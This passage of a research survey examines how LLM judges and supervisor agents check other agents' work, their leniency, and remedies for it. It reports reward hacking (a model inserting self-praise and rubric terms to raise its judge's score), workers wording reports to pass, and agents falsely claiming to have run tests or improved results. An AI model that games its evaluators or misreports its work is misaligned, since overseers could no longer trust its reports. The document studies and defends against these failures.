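As the worker learns which reports pass, the judge's fail recall on that worker's output may fall below the value the developer measured beforehand. Suppose GPT-4o's fail recall drops from 69% to 50% while the share of the worker's output that is good stays at 43%. The acceptance rate then rises from 59% to 70%, so the worker appears to improve even though its work is no better. The share of approved work that is good falls from 70% to 59%.

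*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a related problem. The team trained a model to simulate the environments that agents work in, for example by predicting what a computer's terminal would display after a command. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to raise its score without making the simulation more accurate. It inserted praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

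The Qwen team responded by adding program checks to the reward, since wording can't influence them. It also had the judge compare predictable content by exact match, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. The example shows that training produced the kind of phrase found in work reports because a judge rewarded it. It doesn't show how often trained agents falsely claim to have completed their work, since this model wasn't a worker reporting to a supervisor.

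### A step that ended and a result that is right

Sometimes no judge assesses the result. Orchestration software assigns tasks to agents, tracks them and decides when a step is over. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that such software confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared itself finished. They call this a *coordination contract*. A *verification contract* would establish that the result is correct.

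Their schematic example treats a task as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. An agent can meet all three conditions without running a test. Another program then looks for the text "tests: pass" in the agent's report. That text may summarise a real test run, or the agent may have written it without running one.

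The odds formula also gives the value of a completion marker. If every worker writes "COMPLETE" when it stops, good and failed work are equally likely to carry the word, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In AppWorld, agents reported success in 76% of the failed runs that had a completion entry. Even if they had reported success in every successful run, the ratio would be only 1.3, which would raise the probability that the work is good from 43% to about 50%. Asking the same agent to confirm twice adds little if it repeats its first answer.

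Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a person is responsible for a decision only if they have both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Beyond some rate, a human reviewer still signs each approval but relies on signals such as a green mark from the automatic checks. Adding more checks makes this worse, they argue, because each new mark is quicker to read than the code and draws attention away from it. After an accident, it turns out that nobody in the chain both approved the change and understood it. The reviewer points to the checks, which lead back to the agent's report, and the orchestration software has confirmed only that the agent stopped.

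They see three options, all with serious drawbacks. An organisation can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or let the system deploy its own work and accept liability for the results.

The distinction between ending a step and getting it right is sound, and it matters in practice because more than a third of the agent reports checked in real coding sessions contained an unfaithful claim. The rest of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is less secure. It is conceptual, and they offer no data on how often reviewers approve code they haven't read. Their chain of blame also leads back to the agent's word only if the automatic checks rely on what the agent reported. Many checking systems run the tests themselves, as Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge elsewhere, and a test run is real evidence even if the tests are incomplete.

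Human reviewers have limited time to read, but an organisation can run more supervisor agents as the volume of work grows, so reading time need not limit oversight. Oversight would then depend on the supervisors' fail recall, which is the share of failed work they correctly mark as failed. A person or company would still have to answer for decisions that no human had examined.

### Human supervisors are lenient too

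Human managers also tend to rate generously, especially when the rating has consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Each study varied the stated purpose of a performance rating. Ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay rises and promotions, were on average a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development.

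That shift can matter near a pass mark. If ratings follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average research rating, about 16% of employees fail. Raising every rating by a third of a standard deviation, with no change in anyone's work, reduces this to about 9%.

Before this analysis, the evidence looked contradictory because about half of the studies found the effect and half did not. The difference between administrative and research ratings was larger in real workplaces than in laboratories, and larger when practising managers rated real subordinates. Jawahar and Williams suggest that managers may inflate administrative ratings to avoid delivering bad news, protect an employee's pay rise or encourage a poor performer. A confidential research rating involves none of these motives, so the manager has less reason to inflate it.

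The studies compared ratings with each other, not with a correct verdict. They show that ratings rise when they have consequences, but they don't measure how much bad work managers approve, so they provide no fail recall to compare with a language model's. The closest parallel in the research on LLM judges is Gupta and colleagues' experiment, in which telling judges what would happen to the model under review made them slightly more lenient on average. The causes may be quite different, because a manager has to keep working with the employee and a judge model has no such relationship to protect.

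People also rate their own work higher than their supervisors do, by about a third of a standard deviation in the Western samples of another meta-analysis, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009). Across all samples, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.22, so employees and supervisors also often disagree about who is doing well. Supervisors agree with each other more, with a correlation of 0.65 between their ratings in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. They may agree because they saw the same good work or because they share the same mistaken impression, and the same is true of two model judges that agree.

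This evidence suggests that people can be lenient too, and that putting a person in charge of approvals doesn't automatically remove leniency. It doesn't show whether people or agents make better supervisors, because performance ratings usually sum up months of someone's work, while a supervisor agent decides whether one task is finished. A fair comparison would give human and agent supervisors the same reports on work with known outcomes, and the same time and tools to check them.

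## Experiments with remedies

Making a judge catch more failures is easy, since a judge that rejects everything has a fail recall of 100%, but it is much harder to do so without rejecting more good work. On OSReward, GPT-5.2 was far stricter than GPT-4o but no better at telling good runs from bad ones, and a remedy could easily change a judge in the same way. A gain in fail recall therefore means little without knowing how success recall changed, and some of the experiments below give only one of the two.

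### Writing down what success requires

Self-grounded verification, which Andrade and colleagues propose as a remedy for agreement bias, uses two calls to the same model. In the first call, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run would look like. In the second, it reads the whole trajectory alongside that description and gives a verdict. If the task is to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart, the model might write in the first call that the agent should sort the cases by price and check that its choice is opaque. An agent that takes the first case on the page then fails an explicit requirement.

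Andrade and colleagues think this works because the model writes its notes before the agent's run can influence them. That is a hypothesis, but it could explain why Advani's five-point checklist did nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. His checklist was the same for every task, while these notes are about one task in particular. (The judges and the tasks also differed, so this comparison is loose.)

The method raised the share of failures caught by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the judge also rejected more good runs. If both gains came from the same test and half of its runs had failed, catching 25 points more failures would add 12.5 points of accuracy, so the judge must also have accepted slightly more good runs. If 60% of the runs had failed, the share of good runs accepted would have dropped by about 2.5 points. In either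 case the judge would have rejected few, if any, additional good runs, but the two maximum gains may come from different judges or tasks.

The method also helped when the judge supervised agents during their runs, where a needless rejection can make an agent abandon work that was going well. Success rates rose by 9 percentage points on the web tasks and by 5 on the desktop tasks. They also rose by 8 points on a task in which a robot had to hang a wrench, but this is weak evidence by itself because, with 50 attempts in each condition, it amounts to only four more successes.

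The notes can also be wrong. A judge might write that the agent has to use the shop's sorting function, and then reject an agent that compared all the prices one by one.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Another way to change a judge's behaviour is to show it some finished judgments first. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on edited charts in *ChartJudgeBench*. A user asks for a change, such as moving the legend, and the judge sees the chart before and after. It should accept the edit only if the change is correct and everything else has stayed the same. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro accepted a chart because the legend was in the top left corner, as the user had asked, without noticing that the legend covered one of the bars.

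The table shows the share of flawed edits that five judges rejected, with no examples and with four.

| Judge | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 32.0% |

For Gemini, this means rejecting about 145 of the 172 flawed edits instead of 110. But Wu and colleagues don't report how many correct edits the judges accepted after seeing the examples. Without examples, Gemini accepted 95.1% of them. If that figure also fell by 20 points, Gemini became stricter without getting better at telling flawed edits from correct ones.

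The examples helped most when the judge could already detect the faults. When the same five models picked the better of two charts, Gemini was right in 95.0% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 79.7% and LLaVA-Critic-R1 in 7.8%. A choice counted only if the judge repeated it with the charts swapped, so a judge that always picks the same position scores zero. Four examples can teach a judge to reject a chart because a bar is covered only if the judge can detect the covered bar. This pattern comes from only five models, though, and the gains of the middle two are too small to rank.

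### Vetoes and statistical corrections

Majority votes barely help when judges share the same leniency, so Jain and colleagues let a minority decide. Their *minority veto* for feedback on student programs works as follows:

1. Ask all 14 judges whether the comment is valid.
2. Count the judges that answer "invalid".
3. Reject the comment if there are at least four of them, and otherwise accept it.

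A judge that returns no usable verdict doesn't count towards the veto. About one verdict in ten was missing or didn't match the comment it referred to, and a rule that requires eight "valid" verdicts would count each of these as a vote for rejection.

The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But because valid comments are much more common, nearly two-thirds of the veto's rejections would be mistakes. Of the roughly 6,000 comments, it would reject about 250 valid ones and about 140 invalid ones.

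Jain and colleagues say that the veto strikes a better balance than any single judge, but this depends on the measure. On Youden's *J*, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scores higher (0.37) than the veto of all 14 judges (0.26). The researchers chose the threshold of four for a different purpose, to estimate what share of a model's comments is valid. The veto did this very well, with a largest error of 2.8 percentage points.

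Lowering the veto threshold to a single vote wouldn't solve the problem. No veto could catch the 26% of invalid comments that every judge missed. A single-vote veto could also reject up to about 42% of the valid comments, because only about 58% had a correct verdict from every judge. Some of that 42% had a missing verdict rather than a wrong one.

#### Estimating a worker's real success rate

The second correction accepts that the judges are lenient and calculates what the results would be if they weren't. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's comments is valid, and that a judge has success recall *s* and fail recall *f*. The judge accepts valid comments correctly and some invalid ones by mistake, so

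$$\text{acceptance rate} = g\,s + (1-g)(1-f)$$

If *s* and *f* are known, this can be solved for *g*:

$$g = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - (1-f)}{s+f-1}$$

For example, a judge with a success recall of 96% and a fail recall of 25% might accept 94% of a new model's comments. Then *g* is (0.94 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 90%. If the judge had accepted 95%, *g* would be about 95%. The formula divides by *J*, which is only 0.21 here, so each point of error in the acceptance rate becomes nearly five points of error in *g*.

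Jain and colleagues reduce this problem by using many judges and models at once:

1. Every judge assesses the comments of every model. With 14 of each, this gives 196 acceptance rates.
2. People label the comments of a few models by hand, which gives the true share of valid comments for those models and an estimate of each judge's two recalls.
3. A program looks for the 14 shares and 28 recalls that best reproduce all the acceptance rates. It pays a penalty for straying from the values found by hand, with the heaviest penalty on the fail recalls.
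4. The shares it settles on for the unlabelled models are the estimates.

Without labelled data, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, because it could not distinguish good models from lenient judges. Labels for one model's comments were enough to match the best veto. With five labelled models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points, which Jain and colleagues call a twofold improvement on the veto. That comparison seems unfair to the veto, because its 2.8 points is the largest error across six models, while 1.2 appears to be an average over six tests with one model each.

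The regression estimates a worker's overall success rate. A developer can learn from it that a worker succeeds 80% of the time when the judge's approvals suggest 95%. This helps in choosing between workers, and it supplies the starting odds that a supervisor needs to interpret an approval. Because the regression doesn't judge individual pieces of work, it doesn't reject any good work, but it also can't identify which reports are false. It assumes that a judge's recalls are the same for every worker, which may not hold if a worker has learned from that judge's verdicts how to word its reports. Labeling is also slow; Jain and colleagues estimate that annotating five models' comments took 200 hours.

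### Training a judge to reject failed runs

OS-Shepherd is a pair of open judge models that Sun and colleagues trained to reject failed computer-use runs. Hand-labelling enough runs would have been too expensive, so they had strong models judge a large collection several times and kept only the runs on which these judges almost all agreed. The new models first learned to imitate the strong judges' reasoning and verdicts on about 97,000 examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on false successes that a new model recognised on only some attempts, to make the correct verdict more likely.

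The table gives both recalls before and after training. Each trained model stands below the Qwen model it started from.

| Judge | Success recall, all runs | Fail recall, all runs | Success recall, hard runs | Fail recall, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
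| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

Among all 1,019 runs, training reduced the number of failures the smaller model accepted from about 232 to 81, but increased the number of good runs it rejected from about 5 to 59. It therefore caught nearly three more failures for each additional good run it wrongly rejected, and its *J* rose from 0.59 to 0.73. At OSReward's share of good runs, a run approved by the untrained model has a 65% chance of having succeeded, compared with 82% for one approved by the trained model.

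This is a real improvement in judgment on OSReward. On three benchmarks from other groups, Sun and colleagues found that the trained models still rejected more failures where most runs were successes, but accepted somewhat fewer good runs elsewhere. Balanced accuracy stayed about the same. On unfamiliar tasks, training therefore seems to have made the judge stricter more than it improved its ability to tell successes from failures. The gains may have been larger on OSReward because some of the runs used for training came from the same infrastructure, though not from the same tasks.

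The labels have a weakness too. If all the strong judges mistake a failed run for a success, it enters the training data labeled as a success. Runs on which they disagree are left out, and these are probably the ones a new judge most needs to learn from. This may partly explain why OS-Shepherd still misses about 40% of the hard failures. Its main advantage is price. The verdicts for a modest training run would cost about $68 with the smaller model, compared with about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

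Training a judge can also make it more lenient. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that its developers trained to evaluate images and text. In Wu and colleagues' chart-editing test, the original model accepted 56.4% of the correct edits and rejected 58.7% of the flawed ones. The trained version accepted 77.3% of the correct edits but rejected only 32.6% of the flawed ones. General training in judging does not replace the kind of training OS-Shepherd received, which focused on failures that look like successes.

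### Hiding who wrote the work

If judges favour their own work because they recognise it, disguising the work should reduce this bias. Researchers tested this with reading-comprehension questions that have known answers. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, each with a short explanation.

In the first test, the researchers replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. The edit changed a judge's evaluation of its own answers more than it changed other judges' evaluations of edited answers, which suggests that it worked by disguising the author rather than by making the answer worse. It also did little harm when the judge's own answer was right. Across both kinds of cases, six of nine judges became more accurate.

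The second test tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having each judge first rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. The researchers expected this to reduce self-preference further, but judges chose their own wrong answers *more* often, probably because, with no difference in style left, they chose the answer they agreed with. The rewriting may also have weakened the right answer, since a model that thinks an answer is wrong might not restate the case for it well.

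Rewording a worker's output to disguise its source does not help when the supervisor shares the worker's mistaken belief. If both run on a model that misunderstands how a billing interface rounds amounts, the supervisor will find the worker's code correct however it is worded. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline suggests that shared errors account for much more self-preference than recognition does. When they allowed for questions that the judge found hard, about 90% of the self-preference in earlier studies disappeared, leaving only about 10% that disguise could affect.

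Replacing words is also harder in agent work than in an essay, because changing names in a program can break it, and the commands and file paths in a trajectory have to stay exactly as they are. A simpler measure is to show the work to the judge in a new conversation, which removed the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a model rated a patch in its own earlier turn. This takes a little more computation, but it made the ratings in their coding test more accurate, so there is no reason to expect it to cause good work to be rejected.

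### Measuring the result

All these remedies leave the judge reading an account of the work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when the evaluator can measure the result instead. They had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, and only the evaluator differed:

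- *Self-report.* The evaluator accepted any edit that the agent had made and explained.
- *A judge that reads.* A stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that longer text and decoration could put visitors off.
- *Measurement.* The evaluator accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

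The visitors were simulated. A program calculated the chance of signing up from features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps in the form. The agent could influence this program only by changing the website. To ensure this, Park and Choi put the agent and the program on separate networks and checked before each run that the agent couldn't fetch a secret text from the program's network.

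The agent described its edit as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. The self-report evaluator therefore accepted every edit, and later edits undid 19% of the best result the agent had reached. Of the edits that the reading judge accepted, 44% made things worse. It also rejected 38% of the real improvements, so it was not especially lenient. At most 56% of the edits it accepted were improvements, compared with 44% of all edits, so its approval was weak evidence that an edit had worked.

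The judge did much better on a task whose requirements could be checked in the files, where it accepted no edits that didn't help. A judge that reads carefully may therefore be enough to decide whether a sign-up form has the right fields, but not whether people will fill it in.

Part of this result follows from the design. The measuring evaluator used the same number that defined success, so it couldn't be wrong. The judge had to guess how a page would score under a formula it had never seen. Human visitors might have agreed with the judge on some of the edits.

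Measurement is also harder outside a simulation. Park and Choi used the same simulated visitors before and after each edit, so chance differences between visitors couldn't obscure a small improvement. If a real site had 1,000 visitors before an edit and another 1,000 after it, and the edit raised each visitor's chance of signing up from 10% to 10.5%, the number of sign-ups would still fall more than a third of the time. An evaluator that accepted only increases would then reject a good edit, and chance would also often lead it to accept useless ones. Park and Choi's study is a pilot by two independent researchers with one agent and few runs, so its percentages could change a lot in a larger study.

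#### Conditions that the worker doesn't write

The results of many tasks are easier to measure than sign-ups. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, agents used a storage service with several sites and had to copy a file to another site or delete it from all of them. A copy takes time to arrive, and the service can accept the request and report no problems even if the copy never arrives.

Before the agent starts, an operator writes down what must be true and by when, for example that the file at the other site must have the right number of bytes within 30 seconds. A separate program checks the site every three seconds. The agent does not see the results, and its own statement does not affect the verdict, which can be "fulfilled", "violated" or "not determined".

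Of 56 copying tasks without an artificial fault, 23 missed the deadline. Taking the agent's word that it was done meant accepting 21 of these 23 failures. Checking the site once, when the agent said it was done, meant accepting only one. But a single check can also reject good work, because a file that hasn't arrived when the agent reports may still arrive in time. Checking until the deadline avoids this but takes longer.

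The researchers then made the check binding. If a task missed its deadline, the system either gave the agent another attempt or waited longer, depending on what had gone wrong. Some agents, for instance, had given the destination's ordinary name instead of the internal code the service needed, and the service had accepted these requests without acting on them. The system gave these agents the right code and let them try again. All 106 tasks without an artificial fault finished successfully, so the check took some time but didn't cause any good work to be rejected. When the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, the system closed any task it couldn't rescue and marked it as unverified.

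Repeated attempts are much safer here than with a language model judge, because checking again doesn't make a missing file appear.

However, the check catches only the errors its condition covers. A damaged copy with the right number of bytes would pass unless the operator had also asked for a comparison of the contents. The work of the agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository would have met the condition "all tests pass" but not "the pull request contains the changes". The operators in this study also had templates for only two kinds of task. Somebody has to write the conditions for every other kind, and Anthropic's separate evaluator needed 27 of them for a single level editor.

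### Checking a report claim by claim

A supervisor that can't inspect an agent's result can still check the agent's report against the record of the session. Yang, He and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37% of coding agents' reports, built FaithDetector to do this claim by claim. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 59.71% when the researchers simply asked it to look for them. The test had roughly 480 unfaithful claims, so the model would have missed about 60 with FaithDetector and about 190 without it.

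The improvement probably comes from asking a narrower question. A judge asked "Is this report accurate?" tends to answer from a general impression, which is good even when one of the report's six claims is false. The judge can look up the answer to a specific question such as "Did the agent run the tests in all three folders?"

These percentages don't measure how often the checker flags accurate claims by mistake. Reports in the test had about six claims each, so a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of accurate claims would raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of the completely accurate reports. An unfaithful claim also doesn't always mean that the work failed, so it makes more sense for a supervisor to treat a flag as a reason to look again than as a reason to reject the work.

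The record also limits what this method can find. One agent kept only the summary line of a code check and reported "All clean", and its record seemed to support the claim. The researchers' own labels came from reading the same records, so the 87% covers only false claims that can be detected from them. Only checking the actual results could show how many others there were.

### When there is no external check

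Some work has no result that a program can measure, at least not soon. For example, a supervisor can't query a database to find out whether a summary of the medical literature is fair, or whether a software design will be easy to maintain in two years. But it can often check part of the work. For the summary, it can confirm that the cited studies exist and contain the quoted figures, though this won't show whether the worker left out studies that disagree.

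For the rest, it helps to let the supervisor answer something other than yes or no. The storage system closed cases as unverified when it couldn't confirm them, and in Andrade and colleagues' web tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more failures when it could call a run a partial success. Somebody then has to deal with the undecided cases. If a supervisor marks 20% of good work as unverified and a person then approves it, no good work is lost, but the person has a lot to read.

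People can also check a random sample of the work the supervisor approved. This won't catch most of the bad work, but it gives an estimate of how much there is. If a person checks 50 approvals and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all approvals could still be bad. If the person finds five bad ones, the true share is probably between 3% and 22%. Checking a sample of rejected work is just as necessary, to estimate how much good work the supervisor turns away. The checkers will also make mistakes. On OSReward, two trained annotators who had seen the whole run still disagreed on about one run in six.

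None of these experiments combined notes on what success requires, worked examples and claim-by-claim checks, so it isn't clear how much a supervisor would gain by using several of these remedies together. Their gains may overlap because all three give the judge something specific to look for, and each added remedy could make the judge reject more good work.
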